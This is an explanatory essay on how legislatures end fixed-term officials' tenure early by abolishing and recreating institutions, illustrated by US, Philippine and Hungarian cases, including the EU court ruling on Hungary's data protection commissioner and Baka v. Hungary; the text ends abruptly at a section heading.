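# Abolishing and Recreating an Institution to End Its Officeholders' Terms Early

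## How replacing an institution ends its officeholders' terms

Many countries give judges, regulators, ombudsmen and some other officials a fixed term set by law, during which they can lose the post only on listed grounds. A legislature can get around that protection by abolishing the institution and creating another that takes over all or most of its tasks, because the sitting officials' terms end with the old institution. Hungary's data protection commissioner lost his post this way at the end of 2011. Governments with quite different politics have used the method, and some said they were repairing their opponents' earlier capture of the institution.

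The same question has come up about proposed keyholder bodies, whose members would have to jointly approve the use of a large AI computing facility. Such a body would offer little protection if a government could dissolve it and create another with members it chose.

### Why some officials have fixed terms

The usual argument for fixed terms appears in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 U.S. Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. The Court reasoned that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence against the latter's will". A fixed term therefore needs a second rule, removal for cause, which allows dismissal only on a listed ground such as incapacity, conflict of interest or a criminal conviction. Without that rule, someone appointed for six years could be dismissed at any time before the term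 ends.

The length of the term and the number of grounds for removal are design choices. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, has made recommendations on both for ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public authorities. Its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) recommend a term longer than the mandate of whoever makes the appointment, preferably a single term of at least seven years, and an exhaustive list of removal grounds that covers only incapacity and misconduct.

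These rules also guard against "prior compliance", the European Court of Justice's term in *Commission v Hungary* (2014) for officials deferring to politicians in advance because they fear losing office. This harm can occur without any dismissal. A regulator who expects to lose her job over an unwelcome decision may not make it, and outsiders will not see that she dropped it.

There is also a commercial reason to make regulators of energy, telephones or railways independent. Companies that build power lines, for example, want some assurance that pricing rules will outlast the next election. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says independent regulation signals a commitment to goals beyond political cycles. It counts 87% of its members' energy regulators as independent, 84% in electronic communications, 83% in rail and 76% in water, but only half in air transport.

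In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, and held that the President may remove Federal Trade Commissioners without cause. The President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court kept the for-cause requirement for removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. A president who can dismiss commissioners directly does not need to abolish their commission, so abolishing and replacing an institution matters most where officeholders can still be removed only for cause.

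### Why legislatures can still close the institution

A legislature that could not merge, redesign or close a public body would have to keep every office its predecessors created. American courts took this problem seriously early on. In 1882 Congress passed a law that limited new naval appointments to the number of vacancies and discharged surplus graduates with a year's sea pay. James Crenshaw, a US naval cadet, graduated in June 1883, and the navy had no vacancy for him. He sued for his salary, arguing that he held his office for life because another statute allowed the navy to dismiss an officer in peacetime only after a court-martial.

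The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the naval cadet in 1890. It held that even an express promise never to dismiss him would have made no difference, because "one legislature cannot deprive its successor of the power of revocation". The judges gave the example of a country that had to keep its whole wartime officer corps on full pay for life. Because a naval cadet does not oversee the government, they did not need to weigh independence against flexibility, but they stated the rule for public offices generally.

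The rule has a large exception for offices whose tenure the constitution prescribes. In *State v. Douglas*, an 1870 Wisconsin case, the court accepted that a legislature cannot shorten the term of such an office or give its duties to somebody else. For offices based on an ordinary statute, the court thought any such restriction "would almost paralyze the legislature". How well a fixed term protects an officeholder therefore depends a good deal on where the term is written, because an ordinary majority can usually repeal one set by ordinary law.

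Rules that allow removal only for cause restrict the dismissal of a person, but a law that closes an institution does not formally dismiss anyone. The Supreme Court of the Philippines has relied on that distinction in several rulings, going back to the case of Mr Manalang, who directed a government Placement Bureau. The constitution forbade the removal of civil servants without cause, but when Congress abolished his office, the court found that he had been neither removed nor suspended. An American court made the same point when it wrote that "there can be no incumbent without an office," a line the Ohio Attorney General quoted in 1924.

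In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, the political scientist David Lewis (2004) observed that scholars had assumed fixed terms and similar devices last. He argued that if a later Congress can easily change an agency's structure, the policies an earlier Congress meant to protect are as exposed as any others. He pointed to two well-known US regulators that had disappeared, the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

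### The parts of a replacement law

A hypothetical regulator, the Water Tariff Office, sets the price of tap water. Its head serves a six-year term, and parliament can remove her only for incapacity, a conflict of interest or a criminal conviction. In her third year, a new government wants lower prices before an election, and she refuses to order them. None of these grounds applies to her, so a dismissal would fail in court. The government's majority instead passes a law that creates a Utilities Authority.

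The law first repeals the statute on the Water Tariff Office. That statute set the six-year term and listed the grounds for removal, so the repeal eliminates both.

Next, the termination clause ends the sitting officeholders' terms on the day the new law takes effect. Repeal alone might end the terms, but the clause fixes the date and rules out any argument that the head carries over into the new body. A 1998 Philippine law, the subject of the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Canonizado v. Aguirre* (2000), declared the six-year terms of the members of the National Police Commission "deemed expired" and barred their reappointment, except that the president could give up to two more years to anyone who had served less than two. An exception worded this way lets the president choose which incumbents to keep. Commissioner Jose Percival Adiong got the extension, but Rogelio Pureza, who had joined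 the commission only fourteen months before, did not.

A termination clause can also take effect when a later event occurs. In 1941, Utah's legislature created an Engineering Commission and made its members the state's road commissioners as well. The old road commissioners' terms ended once the governor's appointees to the new body took office. The Utah Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Hammond v. Maxfield* (1942) concerned two of the ousted commissioners, George Abbott, who had five months left to serve, and W. D. Hammond, who had almost two and a half years. The court acknowledged that there was authority for requiring cause if the governor had removed them himself, but that protection did not apply because the legislature had removed them by statute.

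The successor clause transfers the old body's files, staff, property and duties to the new one. The Utilities Authority takes over the pending tariff cases, the engineers and the building, and a household that complained about its bill in November still gets an answer in January. Any competent drafter would include such a clause, but the more smoothly the work continues, the harder it is for the government to argue that the old institution is really gone.

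The law must then say who chooses the first head, and by when. This rule can differ from the one for later appointments. Suppose a two-thirds majority of parliament chose the head of the Water Tariff Office. The new law might let the prime minister nominate the first head of the Utilities Authority some weeks before it opens, to avoid a gap. The government can then fill the post immediately instead of waiting three years.

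When the regular selection takes longer, the law may provide for an interim head to run the new body and sign its tariff orders until the first regular head arrives. But an interim head often has no fixed term, and if the law sets no deadline for the regular appointment, the new body can spend a long time under someone the government can replace at will. The law can also keep the old officials at work for a while. A Philippine labour law of 1989 declared a set of posts vacant but had the incumbents carry on until their successors qualified. This avoided an interruption in the agency's work but did not preserve the incumbents' terms.

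A transitional arrangement is a rule that lets sitting officeholders finish their terms, in the old body or the new one. It takes only one sentence in the law. The head of the Water Tariff Office could lead the Utilities Authority for her remaining three years, or the old office could stay open until her term ran out. When a law covers everything else but omits this rule, it is natural to suspect that the aim is to remove the officeholder. A government can reply that running a large merged authority is a different job that calls for a different person, and sometimes that will be true.

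### Other ways to the same end

A government can make an institution friendlier in several other ways. It can dismiss individual officials for alleged misconduct, though they can then contest the facts. It can lower the retirement age, which keeps the institution but removes everyone above the new limit. It can add seats and appoint a new majority while all the incumbents stay. Or it can leave the officials in their posts and remove some of their powers. The Congressional Research Service lists this last option for the US Congress, alongside breaking up or closing agencies.

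### Why motive is hard to prove

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. The figure counts agencies, so it doesn't measure how often officials lost fixed terms. But because closures are so common, closing an agency after an election does little by itself to prove that the government wanted to remove its officeholders. A new government that thinks having five regulators is wasteful will pass a merger law early on, and so will one that wants to remove an official at one of them. Both will cite cost. The savings may be real even when the government's aim is removal, and in either case some members of the majority will have voted for the savings and others for the removal.

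Judges cannot observe a legislature's motives directly, so they have mostly compared the duties of the old and new offices. Under the Utah Supreme Court's scheme, the legislature's motive is irrelevant if it abolishes an office and puts nothing in its place. If it creates a new office with substantially the same duties, that is a strong sign that it meant "to abolish the officer and not the office". If it merges several offices for economy or efficiency, the loss of a post is incidental and the law stands. The underlying question is whether the legislature acted in good faith, and courts should resolve doubts in its favour.

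The two Utah commissioners lost under this test. The Engineering Commission also ran the state's building and aeronautics commissions and supervised the State Engineer, and the judges could not say from the law's text that the reorganisation was a sham. A new governor had taken office about two months before the legislature met, which suggests a motive for removing the commissioners, but the two ousted men and the two whose appointments they challenged were all Democrats.

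A similar test produced the opposite result in the Philippines. The government argued that the 1998 law had turned the police commission into a new and more civilian body. The Supreme Court examined each change. The commission was now attached to a government department instead of being part of it, the national police chief had become a member, three seats went to civilians and at least one to a woman, and the commission had gained "operational supervision" of the police. The judges thought this last power added little, since the commission already had administrative control and control includes supervision. They found no genuine reorganisation and ordered the ousted commissioners reinstated with full back pay, although their successors had been in office for well over a year.

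A Philippine statute also lists warning signs, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines has applied to reorganisations by the president. They include a significant rise in the number of posts, a new office with substantially the same functions as the abolished one, and replacements who are less qualified than the people they replace. In another ruling, the Supreme Court of the Philippines (2010) mentioned a mere change of job titles, and an agency with ample funds giving economy as its reason. A court can find all of this evidence in budgets and staff lists, without asking legislators what they intended.

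Judges can easily recognize some abolitions as shams. In the United States, state laws that remove local officials of one party to make room for the other are called ripper legislation. The encyclopedia entry *Ripper Legislation* gives the example of the attempt by Pennsylvania's Democratic legislature in 1937 to abolish Philadelphia's civil service commission, then in Republican hands. That year the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1937) ruled against a law that claimed to abolish a commission elected by a city council while providing for new commissioners chosen by the mayor, the controller and their appointees. The judges called the claimed abolition "mere subterfuge". The law would have been harder to challenge if it had given the new commissioners some extra duties, as Utah did four years later, because a test that compares duties is much weaker against such a law.

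## Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011–2014

From 1995 until the end of 2011, a specialised ombudsman elected by parliament, the data protection commissioner, supervised data protection in Hungary. People could complain to the commissioner about the misuse of their personal data, or about a public body that withheld information the public had a right to see. *Az adatvédelmi hatóság függetlenségének mércéje a magyar közjogban*, a study of the office's independence by the legal scholar Nóra Bán-Forgács, lists three holders: László Majtényi (1995–2001), Attila Péterfalvi (December 2001–December 2007) and András Jóri, who took over on 29 September 2008 after a nine-month gap. In *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai*, an article for the news site Átlátszó, Jóri (2026) wrote that he did not know at the time that he would be Hungary's last data protection commissioner.

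The commissioner's six-year term, renewable once, ran until the end of September 2014. Parliament could end it early only by a two-thirds vote, and only on grounds of conflict of interest, "compulsory retirement" or "compulsory resignation". Compulsory retirement applied if he had been unable to do the job for more than 90 days through no fault of his own. Compulsory resignation applied if he had neglected the job for more than 90 days, had deliberately failed to declare his assets or misstated them, or had a final criminal conviction.

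Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party came to power in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. That was enough to remove Jóri, but none of the listed grounds for removal applied to him.

### Jóri and the government

According to Privacy Laws & Business's *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, Jóri conducted high-profile investigations before he lost his post. In autumn 2011 he sued Tibor Navracsics, the minister of public administration and justice, over a speech in parliament some months earlier that he thought had violated his personal rights. The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled against Jóri because it found that the minister had expressed an opinion and had not made false statements of fact, and the minister won again on appeal, according to the Hungarian Government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*.

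Ministers might understandably have preferred somebody else, but a quarrel like this does not prove that the government redesigned the office to remove him. Jóri himself wanted the office to change. In his annual report for 2010, which Bán-Forgács quotes, he described himself as the first person in Hungarian legal writing to propose strengthening the commissioner's powers to act as an administrative authority, one that issues binding decisions as well as recommendations. He wanted parliament to keep electing the commissioner, who would have these powers and his own staff. The government agreed about the powers but gave them to a new body whose head the prime minister would nominate.

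### How the replacement worked

On 18 April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012. It required an independent authority to supervise data protection and did not mention the commissioner. A separate 2011 statute repealed the old data protection act and created the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. The president of the republic would appoint its head for nine years on the prime minister's recommendation. Parliament, which had elected all three commissioners, no longer had a role in the choice.

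The statute's successor clause transferred the commissioner's open files and data to the authority. Parliament also had to amend the many other laws that mentioned him, mostly by replacing his title with the authority's name. For example, it replaced "the data protection commissioner" with the new name in the act on classified information, according to the English translation of the statute on CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law.

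Under a special rule for the first head, the prime minister had to propose a candidate before 15 November 2011, so that the president could make the appointment with effect from 1 January 2012. Jóri was still in office in November, with almost three years of his term left.

The termination clause came last, in Article 16 of the transitional provisions to the Fundamental Law. It ended the incumbent commissioner's term on the day the Fundamental Law took effect. The president of the Supreme Court lost his post in the same constitutional transition. According to Bán-Forgács, the transitional provisions were officially published on 31 December 2011, which was Jóri's last day in office and more than six weeks after the deadline for choosing his successor.

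No transitional arrangement let Jóri finish his term in the old office or the new authority. On 1 January 2012 Péterfalvi, the second of the three commissioners, became the authority's first head. He had advised Fidesz before the 1994 election, but he had also worked for Majtényi for five years and had run the parliamentary commissioners' joint office since April 2008, according to Daily News Hungary's *Attila Péterfalvi appointed NAIH head for another nine years*. Given that experience, his appointment did not show one of the warning signs in the Philippine statute on reorganisations, the replacement of an expert with an amateur.

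### The government's case for a new authority

In its official explanation of the 2011 statute, the ministry praised the existing system as outstanding by European standards but argued that an ombudsman from the mid-1990s could no longer cope with globalisation and the spread of information technology. It argued that an authority could investigate and punish violations more effectively. It also pointed out that the old constitution mentioned the general ombudsman and the commissioner for minorities but not the data protection commissioner. The Fundamental Law would give data protection supervision constitutional rank for the first time.

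Bán-Forgács finds these reasons weak. Parliament could have given the commissioner constitutional status by writing him into the new constitution. It could also have added any stronger powers he needed to his existing office, as Slovenia had done with its own commissioner. Under the old act he could already order a company or public body to block, delete or destroy data it held unlawfully, forbid the processing, and suspend transfers abroad. The Venice Commission reviewed the statute in 2012 and did not find the efficiency argument "fully convincing" either. In its view, an authority's effectiveness depends on its powers and above all on its staff and money, and politicians could have given those to an ombudsman.

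These objections show that the government could have reached its stated goal another way, but not that the goal was a pretext. Two of the three people who had done the job saw some need for tougher enforcement. Péterfalvi and Jóri had both leaned further towards it than Majtényi, who believed an ombudsman should advise and warn. The Fundamental Law also ended the separate standing of the commissioners for national minorities and for future generations, which looks more like a general redesign of the ombudsman system than a plan against one man.

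In some respects, though, the new authority was weaker. Unlike the commissioner, it could not bring cases to the Constitutional Court. The Venice Commission thought the authority seemed more dependent than the ombudsman on those it was supposed to control, because of the prime minister's role in the appointment. It approved, however, of the nine-year term, the strict conflict-of-interest rules and the authority's control of its own budget.

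### The Commission sues

This became an EU matter because a 1995 directive required every member state to have a data protection authority that acted "with complete independence". On 17 January 2012, less than three weeks after Jóri left, the European Commission sent Hungary a formal letter objecting to the early end of his term. The Commission also claimed that the government had not consulted him on the draft statute, and that the statute made it too easy for the president and the prime minister to remove the authority's new head.

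Hungary sent documents to show that it had consulted Jóri, and the Commission dropped that complaint. In April 2012 parliament made it harder to dismiss the new head, Péterfalvi, which settled a second complaint. Hungary refused to give way on Jóri's removal, and in June the Commission took Hungary to the European Court of Justice. Hungary's lawyers later relied in court on the protection that the April change had given Péterfalvi.

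### Whether freedom from instructions is enough

Hungary and the Commission disagreed first about the meaning of "complete independence". Hungary argued that the phrase concerned how an authority does its work. On this reading, an authority is independent if nobody can give it orders and it operates without interruption, and Hungary held that both the old office and the new one met that standard. It also argued that the directive gave no particular person a right to run the authority, so it mattered little if the person in charge changed before the end of a term.

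The European Court of Justice agreed that freedom from instructions is essential but held that it is not sufficient. Its main argument, in paragraph 54 of the judgment, starts from Hungary's own rules. The directive did not say how long a commissioner should serve, but Hungary chose six years and listed the ways in which the term could end. If a state that has done this could still make a commissioner leave early in a way that is not on the list, every commissioner would face that threat throughout the term. The threat could lead some of them into prior compliance with the government's wishes, which the Court held to be incompatible with independence. It added that the same is true when the early exit results from a restructuring of the institution.

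Under the European Court's reasoning, even a sincere reform can break the law, because the next commissioner will still feel threatened by it. The judges therefore did not need to show that Jóri had ever softened a decision. Unlike the judges in the Utah and Philippine cases, they also did not need to ask whether the reorganisation was genuine.

Steve Peers, a scholar of EU law, commented on the case the next day. He equated prior compliance with self-censorship and added that supervisors are also under pressure because one who loses her post early has to find another job. The government may not want to employ her, and private firms may think it unwise to hire someone who is out of favour.

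It is probably true that countries rarely adopt new constitutions and that no commissioner would soften her decisions for fear of one. But a government can often restructure a regulator by ordinary statute, and if restructuring were a valid reason to end Jóri's term, it would be valid in those cases too.

Hungary's better objection was that if the fear of losing office makes an authority dependent, so does the hope of a second term or another public post afterwards. On the Commission's logic, the directive would have to forbid reappointment as well. The Court did not answer this directly. Such hopes can make an official dependent, but one who gives up hope of a second term can do as she thinks right until the end of her first. An official who can lose office at any moment has no such safe period. Hungary's own commissioners could serve a second term, and so could the head of the new authority,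 as Péterfalvi later did.

### Identical tasks and the missing transitional arrangement

The directive left the design of the authority to each member state. Hungary argued from this that it could also replace the authority's head when it changed the design, and that the change was itself an objective reason for ending Jóri's term. The Court addressed this argument in paragraphs 59 to 61.

Both sides accepted that Jóri had not left office on any of the grounds listed in Hungarian law. The Court of Justice therefore found that Hungary had forced him out in breach of the safeguards that protected his term, and had compromised his independence by doing so. It reached this conclusion even though institutional changes were the reason he had to leave.

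The Court then accepted that states may choose any model for their data protection authority and may change it later. But when they change it, they must protect the authority's independence, which includes letting it serve its full term.

Finally, the European Court of Justice found that the commissioner and the authority had essentially the same tasks, even if, as Hungary maintained, they differed fundamentally in organisation and structure. It inferred this from their statutory duties and from the successor clause, under which the authority continued work on the commissioner's files. The Court therefore held that a "mere change in institutional model" could not justify making Jóri leave without transitional measures that let him complete his term.

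In Utah, some extra duties had been enough to save the reorganisation. Hungary's new authority also had extra enforcement powers, but these made no difference to the judges in Luxembourg, who asked whether somebody was still doing the job that Jóri had been appointed to do. The directive required every member state to have a data protection authority, so Hungary could not have abolished the function, and the answer would always have been yes.

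The authority, known by its Hungarian initials NAIH, wrote in its *Annual report 2021* that there had been "no real break, no new beginning" in the supervision of information rights. It is natural for an agency to describe its own history this way, but the statement fits badly with the argument that a wholly different institution required a different head.

Bán-Forgács describes two transitional arrangements that the Commission suggested. Hungary could have applied the new system only after Jóri's term ended, or it could have made him head of the new authority for the rest of his term. Under either arrangement, the government would have had to wait two years and nine months to install its own choice. Under the second, the new authority could still have opened on schedule.

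Melchior Wathelet, the Advocate General (an official who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules), compared Jóri to a judge. He wrote that nobody would think a government had respected judicial independence if it removed a judge early by abolishing his panel and setting up another, even if the new panel was also independent.

The Court wrote that an authority must serve its full term unless "overriding and objectively verifiable reasons" prevent it, but it did not specify those reasons. Redesigning the institution is not enough by itself. The Court left open whether a more drastic change, such as splitting the tasks among several bodies, would be enough.

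### The constitution and the job Jóri did not want

Hungary also argued that it had no choice, because the Fundamental Law and its transitional provisions called for the new authority and ended Jóri's term, and an ordinary statute could not override them. The Court applied its decades-old rule that a member state cannot rely on its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law. The argument was also not very persuasive on the facts, since the same parliament had adopted the constitution, the statute and the transitional provisions within nine months.

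Domestic law gave Jóri little protection. In the American cases, officeholders were safest when the constitution prescribed their tenure. Jóri's tenure rested on a statute, and the government had enough votes to end it in the constitution itself. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down several parts of the transitional provisions in December 2012, but Bán-Forgács notes that it did not annul the rule about the data protection commissioner, so EU law was the only remaining basis for a challenge.

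The government also argued that it made no sense to blame Hungary for not offering Jóri the post of head, since he had criticised the new model in public and told the press he would not accept the post. Wathelet replied that remarks to the press have no legal force. Under Hungarian law a commissioner resigned by writing to the speaker of parliament, and Jóri had never done so. The European Court of Justice also noted that he had not officially resigned.

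This seems right in substance as well as in form. Jóri had said that he did not want a different job in a body he thought badly designed, but that does not mean he was willing to give up the job he had. At most, his remarks made it harder to appoint him to run the new authority. They did not prevent Hungary from keeping the old office open until September 2014.

### Whether reinstatement would wrong the successor

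Hungary argued that the Court should not hear the case because Hungary could not comply with a ruling against it. The only remedy, it said, would be to dismiss Péterfalvi and reinstate Jóri. But Péterfalvi now had a fixed term of his own, and ending it early would repeat the breach that the Commission alleged. Dismissing him would also violate the independence that the Fundamental Law guaranteed to the authority. Hungary added that if he had held office unlawfully, every decision he had made since January 2012 would be open to doubt.

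The Court avoided the dilemma because an action of this kind only decides whether a state has broken EU law. What the state must then do to comply is a separate question, so difficulties with the remedy were no reason to refuse to hear the case. The matter was also not yet over when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired on 7 April 2012, because Jóri's original term still had almost two and a half years to run.

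Wathelet regarded Jóri's removal and Péterfalvi's appointment as inseparable, so if the removal was unlawful, the appointment was too, and Péterfalvi had held his post in breach of EU law since his first day. Wathelet left it to Hungarian courts to consider the validity of the authority's decisions in individual cases.

A comment on Verfassungsblog (2014), a website on constitutional law, said that the finding against Hungary was no surprise but that a good remedy was "harder to see". Péterfalvi was not responsible for how his post had become vacant. If a government could dismiss a regulator by conceding that it had treated her predecessor unlawfully, that would be a new way around fixed terms, and a later government that disliked the incumbent might readily concede this.

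Hungary, however, had created the problem itself. It had set a deadline for nominating the successor while Jóri was still in office, so the post was never vacant for him to return to. If a successor's rights were a complete defence, any government could make an unlawful removal permanent by filling the post quickly. Wathelet's view offers a way to avoid this, since a fixed term is meant to protect someone who holds the office lawfully. But the judges did not adopt it or say whose claim to the post was better.

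### The refusal to limit the judgment's effects in time

If it lost, Hungary wanted the Court to limit the effects of the judgment in time by declaring that the finding did not affect the term of the authority's current head. The Court grants such requests only in exceptional cases. Hungary argued that the legal question was new and that the 2011 statute itself complied with the directive.

The European Court of Justice refused. It held that the words "with complete independence" were clear in themselves and that it had already interpreted them in March 2010, in a case against Germany. That was well over a year before Jóri lost his post, so Hungary could not reasonably have believed that EU law allowed it to end his term early.

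In the German case, which was about state supervision of regional data protection authorities, the judges had already warned that the mere risk of political influence could lead to prior compliance. The threat of losing one's job is a more obvious form of influence than supervision. But the German case involved no dismissal, and Hungary could fairly say that no court had told it what to do about a sitting commissioner during a reorganisation. Peers found the Hungarian judgment unsurprising. Kim Lane Scheppele (2014), in *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective*, thought it "broke little new legal ground" but was still important.

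Privacy Laws & Business inferred from the Court's refusal to protect Péterfalvi's term that Jóri should get his post back. The inference was reasonable, but the Court had not ordered anyone to reinstate Jóri.

### After the judgment

The Court ruled on 8 April 2014, more than two years after the Commission's first letter and less than six months before Jóri's original term was due to end. It declared that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the Commission's legal costs. It did not award Jóri compensation or an apology. Hungary had to take the measures necessary to comply, and it was initially up to Hungary to decide what those were.

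The judgment came two days after a general election that returned the government to power. Peers doubted that this was a coincidence and thought the Court was being politically cautious, though his only evidence was the timing. He also noted that the judges did not mention the wider debate about the rule of law in Hungary, where the Commission had also raised the retirement age of judges and the independence of the central bank.

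Three Hungarian rights groups had warned of the outcome. One, the Eötvös Károly Institute, had told the government in advance that abolishing the commissioner's office would lead the Commission to take action, and all three had written to the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso. After the ruling, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union published the groups' response, *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*. The groups argued that Hungary had wronged both Jóri and every citizen entitled to an independent data protection authority, and that creating a new institution could not repair this. In their view, anyone assessing one of the authority's decisions should bear in mind how the authority was created.

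Jóri did not return to office. Péterfalvi stayed on past the date when Jóri's term would have ended and completed his own nine-year term. President János Áder reappointed him for another nine years from 1 January 2021, Daily News Hungary reported, so his second term runs until the end of 2029.

The ruling mattered more for other countries. It gave every data protection authority in the EU a precedent against being removed through reorganisation, and EU lawmakers later wrote limits on dismissal into data protection legislation. The Court's reasoning could apply more widely, but the Court was interpreting a directive on data protection, so a regulator or ombudsman in another field could rely on the judgment only if EU law also guaranteed that office's independence.

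Péterfalvi was still signing the authority's opinions as its president in August 2026, after the government that nominated him had left office. In one of them, reported in Népszava's *A NAIH kimondta, hogy a hivataloknak a jogszabályi hiányosságok ellenére is közzé*, he criticised how lawmakers had drafted the rules on politicians' asset declarations and told local councils to publish the declarations regardless.

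## Hungary's Supreme Court president, 2011–2016

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, lost his post on the same day as Jóri. The European Commission asked Hungary about his removal but did not sue over it. Baka took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. He had been a judge there from 1991 to 2008.

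Hungary's parliament elected András Baka president of the Supreme Court on 22 June 2009 for a six-year term. As president, he also chaired the National Council of Justice, which administered the courts, and in that role he had a legal duty to comment on bills that affected the judiciary. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the only ground for dismissing him was proven incompetence as a court manager. He could have challenged such a dismissal before the Service Tribunal, a special court for disputes about judges' service.

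### From Supreme Court to Kúria

The Fundamental Law renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name, from 1 January 2012. A successor clause transferred the Supreme Court's judicial work to the Kúria and the administration of all courts to the president of a new National Judicial Office. The Supreme Court's other judges continued as judges of the Kúria. Leaders of other courts also kept their posts until their terms ended, under a transitional arrangement in the new courts act. The termination clause covered only Baka, his vice-president and the people who ran the National Council of Justice.

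Baka's term ended three and a half years early, though nobody in the government had questioned his competence. He stayed at the Kúria as head of a civil-law division. Parliament had amended the outgoing constitution so that it could elect the Kúria's first president before the year ended, and it chose Péter Darák on 13 December, while Baka was still in office.

Baka lost his salary as president, his official residence and his personal protection. Parliament also repealed a lifelong pension supplement for former Supreme Court presidents, except for those who had reached retirement age, so Baka, who was 59, lost that too.

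### The five-year rule

An amendment to the courts bill on 9 November 2011 made Baka ineligible to be elected again once his term ended. It required the president of the Kúria to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary, and years at an international court did not count. Baka had served seventeen years in Strasbourg but fewer than five in Hungarian courts.

The government said the rule would give judges more say in choosing their head and make the choice less political. A country can reasonably want a chief justice who has worked in its own courts. But the Venice Commission pointed out that another Hungarian law counted a judge's long secondment abroad as time in the post he had left. It also thought experience in Strasbourg would be particularly useful to someone whose main job was to keep the case law consistent. It concluded that the rule, though worded generally, had the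 effect of excluding one person.

Even without the rule, the governing parties could have chosen someone other than Baka and given no reason. The president of the republic nominated the candidate and parliament elected him by a two-thirds majority, which the governing parties had. Baka argued that the rule's only purpose was to justify his removal after the fact. An eligibility rule is well suited to this because it applies to every future candidate and names no one.

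Parliament can also write such rules to let a particular person in. *Baka v. Hungary*, a summary by the European Implementation Network, which monitors compliance with the Strasbourg court's judgments, reports a complaint that a new president of the Kúria later gained the post through legislation written for that person.

### Baka's criticism and the bills

The Strasbourg judges went through Baka's public statements in 2011 together with the government's assurances and the successive bills.

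| 2011 | Baka | Government and parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | His spokesman criticises a bill annulling convictions from the 2006 riots | |
| 24 March | He comments on the draft constitution in parliament | |
| 7–14 April | He signs two letters and a joint statement against a lower retirement age for judges | Parliament adopts the lower age (11 April); a Fidesz MP says the court's president will stay (14 April) |
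| 6 July | | The government promises the Venice Commission not to use transitional rules to end terms unduly |
| 4 August | He challenges a law on court procedure before the Constitutional Court | |
| 19–21 October | | The state secretary of justice says the courts bill gives no ground for replacing the chief justice; the bill lets court leaders finish their terms |
| 3 November | He tells parliament that the planned head of court administration would have "unconstitutional" powers | |
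| 9 November | | An amendment adds the five-year rule |
| 17 November | | A new version of the bill still lets court leaders finish their terms |
| 19–23 November | | Members of parliament propose ending Baka's term |
| 28 November | | Parliament adopts the courts act |
| 30 December | | Parliament adopts the transitional provisions |

### How the Court inferred the motive

No official document gave Baka's criticism as the reason for his removal. In an older case from Liechtenstein, the ruling prince had written to a court president that he would not reappoint him because of opinions the president had expressed in a lecture, so the Court had little need to infer the motive. In a Slovak case, a minister's report on the president of the Supreme Court mentioned his views on a constitutional amendment but dealt mainly with how he did his job, and the Court found no interference with his freedom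 of expression.

Baka's case went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges. It held that the sequence of events as a whole was prima facie evidence that Baka had lost his post because of what he said. That moved the burden of proof to the government, since only the government knew its reasons and no Hungarian court had examined them. The government could not meet this burden because the bills referred in general terms to the new constitution and the changes to the court system, without explaining why those changes required a different president.

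The European Court of Human Rights also found support in the widespread belief among journalists and Council of Europe bodies that the government had removed Baka for his criticism. That belief adds little evidence, because many of them had probably inferred this from the same sequence of events.

The government objected that Baka had been criticising its plans since February, and that the reassuring interviews of April and October came after some of that criticism. It is odd that members of the majority were still promising in October that he would stay if they wanted to silence him. The Court replied that the proposals to end his term came shortly after his speech of 3 November, and that parliament adopted them within a "strikingly short time".

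The government later said that it had ended Baka's term because the reform separated the Supreme Court's judicial work from the administration of the courts. But that separation was already in the courts bill that Baka analysed for parliament on 26 October, and the version of 17 November still let him finish his term. The government maintained that only the final text set out the Kúria's new functions in detail. Even so, the main structural change was already in the earlier drafts, so it doesn't explain why the majority changed its mind about Baka in the second half of November.

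The dates do not show exactly why the majority ended Baka's term early. It may have wanted to punish him, or it may simply have preferred a president of its own. Council of Europe monitors noted that in June 2011 parliament had suspended all procedures for appointing judges until 1 January 2012, by which time Baka would be gone, and they took this as a further sign that the legislation targeted him. But if the majority was already planning his departure in June, his November speech cannot have caused it, although his criticism in the spring still could have.

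### Whether the president's job had changed

The government's main defence was that Baka's post no longer existed. It said he had spent most of his time on the National Council of Justice, and the president of the Kúria had no such role. The Kúria also had a new power to review local government decrees and new tasks in keeping the case law consistent.

The Grand Chamber found none of these changes fundamental. The council seat seemed to be an addition to the Supreme Court presidency. If Baka was fit for both jobs in 2009, losing one did not make him unfit for the other. The Supreme Court was already responsible for keeping case law consistent, and the new act mostly added tools and more detailed rules. Baka cited the European Court of Justice's ruling on the data protection commissioner and argued that it should apply even more strongly to a chief justice.

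Hungary's Constitutional Court had reached the opposite conclusion in March 2013, when Baka's vice-president challenged the early end of his own term. The court observed that the old act's chapter on consistent case law mentioned the president only twice, while the new act gave the president or vice-president thirteen specific tasks. It reasoned that new tasks might call for someone with different attitudes and experience. The vote was eight to seven, and the dissenters thought the vice-president's position had not fundamentally changed.

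Counting tasks is a poor way to measure such a change, because a drafter can split one duty into several clauses. The majority's reasoning about attitudes is also hard to limit. Almost any reform gives an institution some new task, and a government can nearly always argue that the task suits a different kind of person.

### A removal without a decision to appeal

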